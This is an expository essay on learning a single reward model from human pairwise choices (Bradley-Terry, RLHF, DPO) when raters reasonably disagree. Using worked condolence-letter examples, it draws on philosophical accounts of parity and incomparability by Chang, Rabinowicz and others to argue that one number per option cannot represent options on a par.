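# Learning one reward when reasonable people choose differently between equally good options

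## How a reward is learned from people's choices

Reward learning means inferring a numerical score, the reward, from people's choices, so that engineers can train a machine to score well. Developers of language models use it for qualities that no program can check, such as tone. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a score to their choices. The usual method assumes that every answer has one true value and that choices reflect this value with some random error. That assumption is fair for many pairs, but doubtful when neither answer is better and people can reasonably choose either.

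Take a request for a letter of condolence. Raters (the people who compare answers) see two letters at a time and pick the better one. Suppose that two qualities matter, warmth and clarity, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and that there are four letters:

| Letter | Warmth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| A+ (A, slightly improved) | 8.1 | 4 |
| C (a poor letter) | 3 | 3 |

Half of the raters prefer letter A to letter B, and half prefer B. They have all read both letters carefully, and nobody has made a mistake. Some think a grieving reader needs warmth above all, and others think she needs a letter she can take in at one reading. If the same raters compare A with letter C, which is less warm and harder to take in, and 95 in 100 choose A, the other five have probably misread something or clicked the wrong button.

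### From choices to a trained language model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions.

Developers first collect choices by sampling two answers to the same prompt and asking a rater to compare them. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the book, contrasts two rating scales. One has five points, with "tie" in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude model, has eight points and no middle, so the rater has to lean one way. Whichever scale they use, almost all developers then reduce the reply to one chosen answer and one rejected answer. This format cannot record a tie, an abstention or a "cannot compare". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that some labels now also come from AI systems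 or automatic checkers.

Second, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is usually another copy of the language model, with a small extra layer that lets it output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

Third, they train the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the standard objective for this step, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the explicit reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

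Learning a reward from people's choices is now one part of a language model's later training, which Lambert divides into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning handles tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a condolence letter.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Write r(A) for the reward of A. Then

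P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

or, in a form that is easier to use, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference in reward:

ln [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = r(A) − r(B)

Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Suppose that a share p of many raters choose A over B, and let P be the probability that the model gives to that choice. The average loss is −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P equals p. So if the model is free to fit the pair, the reward gap it arrives at is simply the log-odds of the split:

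| Split | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 95/5 | 19 | 2.94 |

In the example, A and B get the same reward, and C lands 2.94 below them.

The size of these numbers is partly arbitrary. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the amount of noise differ from prompt to prompt and shows that choices then reveal the reward gap only relative to that noise, so doubling both leaves every probability the same. A gap of 0.85 could therefore come from careful raters who face a small difference in quality or from careless raters who face a large one. A gap of zero is the exception, because it stays zero on any scale.

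The fitted gap also depends on how many slips one assumes. An early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. Its model included a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that people err at some constant rate however large the gap. This caps the modeled chance of choosing the better option at 95%. A 95/5 split then fits an arbitrarily large gap, with all five dissenters counted as slips. A 70/30 split gives a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85, and an even split still gives zero.

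Instead of choosing a clip, raters in that experiment could say that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted an "equally good" answer as half a choice for each clip and dropped the pairs that a rater could not compare. Counting ties this way makes the training objective the same whether a hundred raters all call clips A and B equal or fifty firmly prefer A and fifty firmly prefer B. In both cases, the raters contribute 50 ln P + 50 ln(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, where P is the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A.

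In practice nobody sees the even split, because each answer in reward modeling usually appears in just one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point this out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. With so few comparisons per answer, a reward model has to generalize across similar answers. One rater picks a warm letter over a clear one, and another picks a clear letter over a warm one for a different request. The split appears only when the two choices are considered together, so a developer reading the file line by line would find no pair marked as contested.

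### Two readings of the random term

The rewards in the formula are fixed but the choices vary, so something random must also affect each choice. Suppose each option has a reward plus a random term, and the rater picks the option with the larger sum. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the Bradley-Terry formula follows. The derivation does not specify what the random term represents, and psychologists and economists have interpreted it differently.

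The psychological reading came first. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces it to Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959. They treated individual choice as partly random, so the same person may choose differently when shown the same pair twice. Reward learning adopted this view and added a fixed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the common assumption that there is one "ground-truth" reward, which nobody can observe, and that the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its lead in reward. AI researchers often call such a chooser "noisily rational" because they usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the rewards are close. On this reading, letters A and B have the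 same true value, and each rater chose more or less at random and might choose differently tomorrow.

Daniel McFadden, the economist who shared the prize, started from the opposite assumption, that nothing about an individual's choice is random. In his model, a person's utility has one part that is common to everyone with the same observed attributes and another that belongs to that person alone, which the background paper calls "idiosyncratic taste variations". Both parts are fixed, and chance comes in because the analyst draws a person from the population without knowing her tastes. If the unknown part has a Gumbel distribution, the same formula follows. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* states more generally that a choice is fully determined by all the factors behind it, seen and unseen, and that the probability reflects the factors the researcher cannot see.

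McFadden studied commuting. In ACCESS Magazine, he recalls noticing in the 1960s that where tastes differ, self-interest will lead some people to one option and others to another. His team used this idea to forecast the share of work trips that the San Francisco area's new rail system would carry. They predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. It would be odd to call the other 94% of trips mistakes, yet economists had long treated variation in choices similarly. In the abstract of his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2000) complains that they used to put departures from the predictions of consumer theory into a disturbance term and blame faulty measurement, when the cause might be unobserved factors within people or across them.

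A simple model of taste shows how raters can split evenly between letters A and B without anyone making an error. Suppose each rater puts a weight w on warmth and 1 − w on clarity, with w between 0 and 1. Letter A is then worth 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w to that rater, and letter B is worth 8 − 4w. The rater picks A if w is above one half and B if it is below. If half of the raters have weights above one half and the rest have weights below it, the split is 50/50, and each rater would choose the same letter if asked again. Letter C is worth 3 whatever the weight, while A is always worth at least 4. Different weightings therefore cannot explain why five raters chose C, and those raters probably made a mistake.

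In this small dataset, it makes sense to attribute the randomness in people's choices to differences in taste for one pair and to error for the other. The Bradley-Terry model uses a single random term for both. It gives reward gaps of 0 and 2.94, and would give the same gaps if the explanations were swapped.

The choice between the readings often comes down to vocabulary. Sun and colleagues state the assumptions needed to apply the formula to raters: every answer has a fixed "oracle" utility, each rater adds a personal "bias" to it, and the outcome of a comparison is certain for a given rater. This has the same structure as McFadden's model, with a common part, a personal part, and no randomness within the person. Calling the personal part a "bias" makes it a departure from the truth. Sun and colleagues also note that one can derive the same formula by putting the randomness somewhere else.

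A good fit to the choices is therefore not evidence for either reading, and more data of the same kind will not help much. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that paired choices alone are not enough to determine the mix of preferences among raters who differ. That requires more information, such as rankings of three or more answers.

### When a split is not an error

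Specialists know that raters differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and adds: "Two reasonable annotators may disagree." Formal models now often allow for this too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater their own utility function and adds Gumbel noise, so the model includes both taste and error. The standard pipeline it then describes pools everyone's choices and fits one reward to them. When raters differ, this step also assumes a way to merge many people's preferences into one, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a social-choice assumption. DPO makes the same assumption because it keeps the difference in reward, though it leaves that difference implicit.

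How much this matters depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose 70 in 100 raters prefer A, the warmer letter, to B, the clearer one, which gives A a reward 0.85 higher. If the other 30 made a mistake, A is the better letter, and a language model that learns to write warm letters will serve them too, since they would agree on a second look. If they simply care more about clarity, the gap is closer to a measure of how many raters prefer each letter, and the same training gives the 30 a letter they have good reason to like less. Even a gap of zero, which results from an even split, is open to doubt. It implies that A and B are worth exactly the same, so any improvement to A, however slight, should put it ahead of B. Yet many of the raters who prefer B would still prefer it to a slightly improved A, and it is far from obvious that they would be wrong.

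Lambert's lecture lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions about preference data. The letters suggest that the answer varies from pair to pair, since the choices of C were noise, unlike the choices of B. This leaves the more specific questions of when it is a mistake to treat a split between raters as error, and how a language model trained on that mistake behaves.

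## What it means for neither of two options to be better

To put neither the warm letter A nor the clear letter B first, a reward model must give both the same number, because one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. Most people think of value this way too. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Ruth Chang treats this idea as part of the "standard view" and notes that it makes value similar to length and weight. Of two planks, either one is longer or they are the same length. If value works this way and neither letter is better, the two must be exactly equal. Chang argues that value often works differently, and the dispute over her argument has produced definitions that fit A and B well.

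### Five explanations

Chang's best-known example compares Mozart and Michelangelo. Many people will not call either the better artist, and at least five things could explain why.

The two may be exactly equal in value. This is a demanding claim, because any improvement to one would then make it better than the other. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, imagines a Mozart who lived a little longer and had time for another Requiem and a couple more operas. If the real Mozart exactly equals Michelangelo, the longer-lived Mozart must be better than Michelangelo. Likewise, if A and B are exactly equal, A+ must be better than B.

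Chang's own answer is that the artists are on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains this with a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. Both are delicious, but one is tart and cold and the other sweet and warm. The difference in tastiness between them is not zero, but it favors neither. She thinks two things are on a par if they have very different qualities but belong to "the same neighborhood" of value overall. Letters A and B seem to meet this condition, since they comfort in different ways and are both much better than C.

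Or perhaps the artists are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are neither equal nor on a par. Incomparability is easy to confuse with incommensurability, which is only the lack of a common unit. Chang points out that achieving a lifetime's goal does far more for a person's life than a gourmet meal, although no unit measures both. So people may be able to compare the letters even if no unit measures both warmth and clarity. If A and B were incomparable, each would rank above C, but they would have no ranking against each other.

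A fourth possibility is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and the meaning of "bald" does not settle their case. "Better artist" may be vague in the same way. One of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equal) would then hold between Mozart and Michelangelo, but nothing would settle which. "Better letter" may also leave open how much warmth counts.

Finally, there may be a definite answer that nobody knows. Suppose the correct weights are 0.47 on warmth and 0.53 on clarity. Letter A is then worth 5.88 and letter B 6.12, so B is better, and all raters who prefer A are mistaken, even those who read both letters carefully.

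### The small-improvement argument

Chang's argument against exact equality has a long history. She traces it to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage had already used related premises in 1954 as a behavioral test for telling preference from indifference. Here it is for the letters, with every comparison being about how well a letter would comfort its reader:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
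2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not exactly equal. If they were, either could replace the other in any comparison, and since A+ is better than A, it would also be better than B. Premise 3 rules that out.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not exactly equal to B.

Few people would deny premise 2, but the improvement has to be in the respect being compared. Clipping a ten-dollar bill to letter A would make the package worth more but the letter no more comforting, so premises 2 and 3 would no longer be about the same thing. Chang therefore fixes one respect of comparison for the whole argument. Money counts as an improvement when price is part of the comparison. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) considers trips to Australia and South America that he judges to be on a par, and finds that they remain so when the Australian trip is discounted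 by $100.

The improvement must also be large enough to notice, and few raters could detect a tenth of a point of warmth. Chang suggests making the improvement bigger. If one dollop of cream on the pie is too little to taste, she adds two and some cinnamon. This works for the letters too, because even if A's warmth rises by a full point, from 8 to 9, anyone who puts a weight below 0.44 on warmth still prefers B.

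Premises 1 and 3 are easier to dispute. A rater's failure to see that A is better does not show that A isn't better. There may be a fact about which letter is more comforting that is too subtle for anyone to detect, and A+ may in fact be better than B. Philosophers call this view epistemicism.

Chang's first reply is that people have authority over some comparisons. You can settle whether sorbet or pie tastes better to you right now by tasting both. If neither tastes better, and adding cream to the pie still does not make it taste better than the sorbet, there is no hidden fact left to discover. She says the same about whether a week of severe pain is worse for you than a year of moderate headache. This is convincing for dessert, but it does not carry over directly to the letters, because a rater has much less authority over which letter would comfort a stranger than over which she would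 rather receive herself.

For cases of that sort, Chang also replies that knowledge is too high a standard. Someone on the way to work can be certain enough that she turned off the kitchen lights that she doesn't need to go back. She would need to be more certain that she hadn't left a baby in the car. In the same way, Chang argues, people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. The stakes in choosing between two decent letters are closer to those in the kitchen lights case. But this reply shows only that someone may reasonably act on premises 1 and 3. An epistemicist can accept that and still think one of them is false.

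The objection from vagueness is harder to answer. Rabinowicz points out that A+ could be definitely better than A without being definitely better than B, even though one of the three familiar relations definitely holds between A and B. For example, suppose that "better letter" is vague, and that any weight on warmth from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way of making it precise. At any weight except 0.5, one of the letters A and B is better, so premise 1 is false. At 0.5, A and B are equal, but A+ is better than B, so premise 3 is false. At every acceptable weight, one premise or the other fails, but each can seem plausible by itself because no particular weight is the right one.

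In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) credits the philosopher John Broome with a neat defense of the view that such cases are instances of vagueness. Elson thinks the defense fails, but he holds a version of the view himself.

Chang has two objections to the view that hard choices are indeterminate. Hard choices are not plausibly about the meanings of words, and if it were indeterminate what to do, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily. People do not choose a career or a spouse that way, and she thinks they would be irrational if they did. Elson disagrees with her but calls her arguments incisive. They are weaker for condolence letters, because a rater who flipped a coin between A and B would not obviously be foolish. The small-improvement argument therefore makes a good case that A and B are not known to be exactly equal, and a weaker case that none of the three familiar relations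 holds.

### Comparable in a fourth way, or not at all

Even if the argument succeeds, A and B might be incomparable. *Parity and Comparability* divides Chang's case for parity into three claims: in some pairs, neither item is better and the two are not equal; the items in those pairs are still comparable; and vagueness does not explain these cases. Her chaining argument is meant to establish the second claim.

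The argument, as Elson presents it, starts with Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor. Mozart is plainly a better artist than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Suppose Talentlessi improves slightly, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. According to Chang, a small improvement in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If that is right, Mozart is still comparable with the improved sculptor, and so with Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and they are not equal, they must be comparable in some fourth way.

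The letters form a similar chain. C is worse than A, and sixty improvements of a tenth of a point each, ten in warmth and fifty in clarity, turn C into B. It is hard to believe that any single improvement makes the letter impossible to compare with A.

But this kind of reasoning can also lead to false conclusions. A person with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. Philosophers call such an argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, and it relies on the vague boundary of a word like "rich". Rabinowicz finds the chaining argument too similar to a sorites to be convincing. The chain could begin with letters that are definitely comparable with A, pass through some that are neither definitely comparable nor definitely incomparable, and end with a letter that is definitely incomparable with A. Chang limits her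 principle to comparisons that people make by informal balancing, since a formula might produce a sudden break, but those are also the comparisons where one would expect blurred boundaries.

Elson turns this into a dilemma. If the boundary between comparable and incomparable is vague, the chaining argument is most plausibly a sorites. If the boundary is sharp, some single step crosses it, and the principle that no step can cross it is just the negation of the opponent's view. He adds that the dilemma does not show that parity is false.

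Chang also has a more practical reason to reject incomparability. People choose between careers, cities and partners as rational agents, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. She doubts that this could be rational if the options were incomparable. But the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a pear and a banana may be incomparable, and that wanting the pear can still make it rational to choose it. Chang answers that if this desire is relevant to the comparison, it should have counted from the start, and if it is irrelevant, bringing it in changes the question.

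It seems safer to assume that letters A and B are comparable. Both are meant to do the same job, raters easily place both above C, and a large enough improvement to either would clearly make it the better letter. These reasons don't prove that A and B are comparable, since someone who thinks they are incomparable can accept all of them.

### Better as what people must prefer

So far, parity is mostly a matter of what two things are not. Joshua Gert, in a 2004 paper, proposed a positive account, which Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, corrected and extended. It starts from an old idea, which goes back at least to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, that the better of two things is the one it is correct to prefer. Gert noticed that "correct" can mean either that people must have a preference or only that they may have it. On Rabinowicz's version:

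- A is better than B if people must prefer A.
- A and B are exactly equal if people must be indifferent between them.
- A and B are on a par if people may prefer A and may also prefer B.
- A and B are incomparable if people may not prefer either and may not be indifferent.

"Must" and "may" here refer to rationality, not morality, and apply to people who know what they are comparing. A person may prefer either letter to the other, though not both at once, and two people may have opposite preferences. Gert describes people with the same information and the same standards who "could make different, but equally rational choices". A permissible preference is one that a fully informed person may hold without making a mistake, while another may hold the opposite one.

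Gert's own definition of parity was stricter. It implied that if A and B are on a par, anything better than A must also be better than B, which would rule out the cases that motivated Chang. Rabinowicz dropped the extra condition that caused this.

He also replaced Gert's model of the idea. Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference and counted one option as better only if its whole range lay above the other's. If the weight on warmth in the letters example runs from 0.4 to 0.6, A is worth between 5.6 and 6.4, and A+ between 5.64 and 6.46. The ranges overlap, so Gert's rule fails to rank A+ as better than A, even though A+ is just as clear and slightly warmer.

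No other choice of ranges would help. We can add B+, a slightly clearer version of B, and suppose that each improved letter is better than its own original but not better than the other original. Gert's rule then requires the range of A+ to lie wholly above that of A, and the range of B+ wholly above that of B. If A's range has the higher top, the range of A+ lies above the ranges of both A and B, so A+ is better than both, contrary to the supposition. The same is true of B+ if B's range has the higher top.

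Rabinowicz's remedy is to consider whole rankings of the letters, only some of which are permissible. A+ is better than A because it comes higher in every permissible ranking. The resulting ranking of options, called the unanimity ranking, puts one option above another only if every permissible ranking does.

### The letters at different weights

Why would more than one ranking be permissible? Rabinowicz's 2011 paper suggests an answer for options that have several dimensions. If people could set the relative weights of the dimensions in different ways with equal justification, each set of weights supports its own ranking. Suppose, then, that any weight on warmth from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible:

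| Weight on warmth | A | A+ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.64 | 6.40 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.46 | 5.60 | 3.00 |

At every weight, A+ ranks above A and all three good letters rank above C, so A+ is better than A and all three are better than C. The ranking of A and B reverses at a weight of 0.5, and the ranking of A+ and B reverses at about 0.494, so the letters in each of these pairs are on a par. Unlike equality, parity is therefore not transitive. A+ is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A, but A+ is better than A.

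If 0.5 is the only permissible weight, A and B are both worth exactly 6, so everyone must be indifferent between them, and A+ is better than B. In this example, A and B are on a par instead of exactly equal when several weights are permissible.

Larger improvements can end parity, depending on which quality they improve. Raising A's clarity from 4 to 5.4 puts it ahead of B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Raising its warmth to 10 does not, because the two letters then tie at a weight of 0.4. The size of the improvement also limits what the small-improvement test can establish. If the permissible weights run only from 0.495 to 0.505, A and B still change places and so are on a par, but A+ is already better than B at every weight in that range. If the improved letter fails to beat B, then, the originals were not exactly equal, but if it does beat B, they may or may not have been.

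The definitions also allow relations with no familiar name. Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.5 a rater is indifferent between A and B, and at any higher weight she prefers A. A is not better, because nobody is required to prefer it, and the two are not on a par, because nobody may prefer B. People may prefer one option, prefer the other, be indifferent, or have no attitude that settles the comparison. Rabinowicz counts fifteen relations, one for each combination of these attitudes that may be permissible, and parity covers four of them.

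In three of these four, another attitude is permissible besides the two opposite preferences. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, a rater may weigh warmth and clarity equally and be indifferent between A and B. If she reports a tie, she reports her own attitude correctly, but the letters are still on a par rather than exactly equal.

The weights in the same table can be read in two ways. If they are permissible bases for preference, it is definitely false that A is better than B, and definitely true that the two are on a par. If they are ways of making the vague word "better" precise, neither letter is definitely better, but it is definitely true that A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good. Rabinowicz's 2011 paper rejects this second reading. The numbers are the same on both readings, so only an argument about what the weights represent could decide between them.

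The choice affects what one can say about raters who disagree. Suppose some strictly prefer A and others strictly prefer B:

| Relation between A and B | Is A+ better than B? | Who is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | Yes | Both groups, since they should be indifferent |
| On a par | Not if the improvement is small enough | Neither group |
| Incomparable | Usually not | Both groups, since they should have no preference |
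| Vague which is better | Nothing settles it | At least one group, but nothing settles which |
| Unknown which is better | Perhaps | At least one group, but nobody knows which |

The last row is the only case in which more careful raters might discover that one side was right. Treating disagreement as error assumes this case. If the relation is vague, at least one group is still mistaken, but no further evidence would identify it.

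Rabinowicz's analysis does not show that any two letters are actually on a par. He says in the 2009 paper that he aims only to show that parity is possible. The analysis also does not determine which weights are permissible. Half of the raters put more weight on clarity, but this does not show that doing so is permissible. Someone who thinks that 0.5 is the only defensible weight can accept every definition and conclude that A and B are exactly equal. It would be strange, though, if a grieving reader's needs determined the correct weight to two decimal places.

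### Preferring something that is not better

A natural objection is that a rater who prefers A to B must think A is better. If the letters are on a par, A is not better, so her preference includes a false judgment, and a preference that rests on a falsehood seems impermissible. Rabinowicz credits this objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud and gives several replies in his papers.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to separate preference from judgment. A may seem better to a rater even though she judges that the two options are on a par, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. But this makes her preference seem like an illusion, which is odd if the preference is reasonable.

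Another explanation relies on the weights. A rater who puts a weight of 0.6 on warmth finds the reasons for A stronger, by 6.4 to 5.6, but she knows that a weight of 0.4 would have been just as defensible and would have favored B. She can therefore prefer A on balance and still deny that it is better, since "better" would mean that every defensible weighting favored it. A thoughtful rater might explain her choice this way, and the explanation doesn't assume that she is under an illusion.

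The most radical reply, which Rabinowicz (2012) proposes in *Value Relations Revisited*, redefines preferring A to B as favoring A to a higher degree than one favors B. Each attitude has a single object, so a person can favor one option more without comparing the two. The proposal also helps with Mozart and Michelangelo, since a person can admire an artist but cannot literally choose one. It fits raters less well, because their task is to compare two answers.

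Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, argues that three of Rabinowicz's replies fail. He proposes instead that the opposite preferences are only relatively permissible. His proposal relies on the distinction between sufficient and decisive reasons for a preference. A rater could have sufficient reason to prefer the warm letter without having a reason that defeats the case for preferring the clear one.

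Other critics think the analysis misses an attitude. Rossi (2015) reports in *Value and Preference Relations* that Johan Gustafsson holds that every value relation should have a matching preference relation. "Better" matches preference and "equal" matches indifference, but nothing in Rabinowicz's account matches "on a par". Rossi replies that Gustafsson must either give up this symmetry or lose the idea that several preferences can be permissible at once. He also restates the small-improvement argument in terms of what people are required to prefer. It then concludes that nobody is required to prefer A, to prefer B or to be indifferent. All three attitudes may still be permissible, as they are for A and B at weights from 0.4 to 0.6.

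Rating forms usually ask which of two answers is better. If the two are on a par, neither is better, though one rater may reasonably prefer the first and another the second. A rater who must name the better answer will then have to give a response that is, strictly speaking, false.

### Picking and preferring

A rater with no preference may click on A because she must choose an option to continue. Choosing without a preference is called "picking", a term Chang takes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Chang uses it only for arbitrary choices between equals, like taking one of two identical cans from a shelf, and calls an arbitrary choice between incomparable options "plumping". Both are picking in the wider sense of choosing without a preference.

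A rater who picks between two letters may be indifferent, meaning that she has weighed them, found them equally good, and is equally ready to take either. Or she may see reasons on each side and be unable to balance them. Rabinowicz calls this an unresolved conflict and argues that a choice made in that state does not reveal a preference, since a preference is a disposition to choose on the balance of reasons. If we replace A with a slightly better letter, A+, the indifferent rater will prefer it to B, while the conflicted rater will probably still be unable to decide.

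A rater with a permissible preference is in a different position from both. If she weighs warmth at 0.6, for example, A comes out ahead, and she chooses it for that reason. Her choice is no more arbitrary than a choice of A over C. A and B are still on a par because another weighting would have been equally defensible. She would probably choose A again next week, whereas someone who picked could easily switch.

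Chang gives a more ambitious account of choosing between options that are on a par. In her view, committing to something that one option offers creates a new reason. Someone who must choose between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person can commit to the financial security of law. A third may drift into law school because it is the easiest path or will please her parents, which Chang also regards as rational.

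A rater's commitment would explain how her preference for A can be firm and well founded even though A is not better. But a commitment gives a reason only to the person who makes it. A rater's commitment to warmth doesn't give the grieving reader, or another rater committed to clarity, a reason to prefer a warm letter. Commitments are therefore a better guide to how people should run their own lives than to which letter they should recommend to someone else.

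### Differences of other kinds

The analysis applies only to people who know what they are comparing and are answering the same question. In many disagreements between raters, one of these conditions does not hold.

The simplest failure is a slip, where a rater prefers A but clicks on B. Her choice does not express her preference, so we don't need to ask whether that preference is permissible. A rater who is missing information, by contrast, does express a real preference. Suppose the request mentions that the reader is still learning English, and one rater skips that line and prefers A. Her preference may be sensible given what she read, but if reading the line would change her mind, her disagreement with the others is not evidence that the letters are on a par.

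Raters may also be answering different questions. Rabinowicz discusses a hotel manager who gives an impoverished family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better as accommodation, but the ordinary room may be just as good as a shelter. Likewise, one rater may compare A and B as pieces of writing and another as comfort for a widow. Both could be right, because B could be the better piece of writing and A the more comforting letter, with no parity in either respect. Clearer instructions would remove the disagreement.

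Clashing interests can look even more like parity. Suppose two brothers each prefer the draft of a family letter that makes him look more generous. Each is right about which draft is better for him, but "better for me" is a different standard for each brother, so their preferences do not show that the drafts are on a par as letters. The same is true of many of the commuters Daniel McFadden studied. The train may be better for a commuter who lives beside a station, and the car better for one who lives beside a highway. A reason for a preference can also have no bearing on which option is better, as when a rater gets a bonus for favoring longer answers.

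A weighting can also be unreasonable. Suppose the permissible weights on warmth run from 0.4 to 0.6, and a rater uses only 0.1. She prefers B to A, but so do some raters with permissible weights, so that choice cannot reveal her mistake. Her mistake shows when she compares B with a colder, slightly clearer letter that scores 2 for warmth and 8.5 for clarity. She prefers that letter to B, by 7.85 to 7.6, although B scores higher at every permissible weight.

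## What the standard model does with choices between evenly matched options

The Bradley-Terry model represents every split between raters as a difference between two reward scores. When neither option is better, the size of that difference depends on how the raters happen to divide and on what else they compared.

An even split between letters A and B is the mildest case. Equal rewards don't push the language model toward either warmth or clarity, so they do no harm as long as nothing else enters the comparison, even if the letters are on a par. The rewards will rarely be exactly equal, though. With 100 raters who are equally likely to choose either letter, chance alone typically moves the gap between the rewards about 0.2 away from zero.

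An uneven split is more misleading. Suppose A and B are on a par, and 70 of 100 raters prefer A because they put more weight on warmth. The model then scores A 0.85 higher than B, but that lead reflects who the raters are. If the developer had hired from a pool in which 70 in 100 care more about clarity, B would have led by the same amount. The lead also doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers A. A rater with a weight of 0.51 on warmth puts A ahead by 0.08 points and one with a weight of 0.6 puts it ahead by 0.8, but each contributes one choice.

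### Adding a slightly better letter

The slightly warmer letter, A+, causes a different problem. Suppose 100 raters compare each pair among A, A+ and B. They prefer A+ to A by 95 to 5, and the five votes for A are mistakes. They split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B, because a tenth of a point of warmth is too little to change how anyone chooses between warmth and clarity.

No set of rewards can produce all three results, so the fit has to be a compromise. If B ties with A and with A+, all three letters have the same reward. But the direct comparison of A+ with A requires a gap of 2.94.

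We can work it out from a property of the Bradley-Terry model: at the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each letter equals the actual number. Each letter appears in 200 comparisons, of which A+ wins 145, B wins 100 and A wins 55. Since A+ is as far above 100 wins as A is below, we can set the reward of B to 0, that of A+ to x and that of A to −x. Matching the wins of A+, in hundreds, gives

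1 / (1 + e^−2x) + 1 / (1 + e^−x) = 1.45

and x comes to about 0.66. The rewards are therefore +0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model misses each result by 16 percentage points. It underestimates the nearly unanimous preference for A+ over A, and it predicts two-to-one majorities for A+ over B and for B over A, though the raters split evenly on both. Hiring more raters would not reduce these errors, because the same percentages would give the same fit.

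The exactly even split between A+ and B is a simplification. If the raters' weights on warmth are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, a few of them switch to A+ because of its extra tenth of a point, and A+ beats B by about 53 to 47. The rewards hardly change, at 0.76 for A+, 0 for B and −0.62 for A.

### Why one number is not enough

The compromise results from a more general limit. If each letter has a single number, "neither is better" has to mean that the numbers are equal, and two letters that each equal a third must equal each other. Single numbers therefore cannot represent parity, because A+ and A can both be on a par with B even though A+ is better than A.

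A single score per letter can't represent all these comparisons, even if we add a threshold and count one letter as better only when its score is higher by more than, for example, 1.5. The threshold does work for three letters. If A scores 1, B scores 2 and A+ scores 3, then A+ is better than A, and neither is better or worse than B. But it fails, as Gert's ranges did, when we add B+, a slightly clearer version of B. Whatever the threshold, A+ must score above A by more than that amount and B+ must not, so A+ must score higher than B+. The same reasoning about B requires B+ to score higher than A+, which is a contradiction. Two numbers per letter would be enough here, such as its values at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, with one letter counting as better only if it is higher on both.

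The philosopher Goodman (2021) builds a much broader argument on this limit in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number. Reinforcement learning also adopts what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. Goodman argues that if Ruth Chang is right about parity, the hypothesis fails whenever options are on a par.

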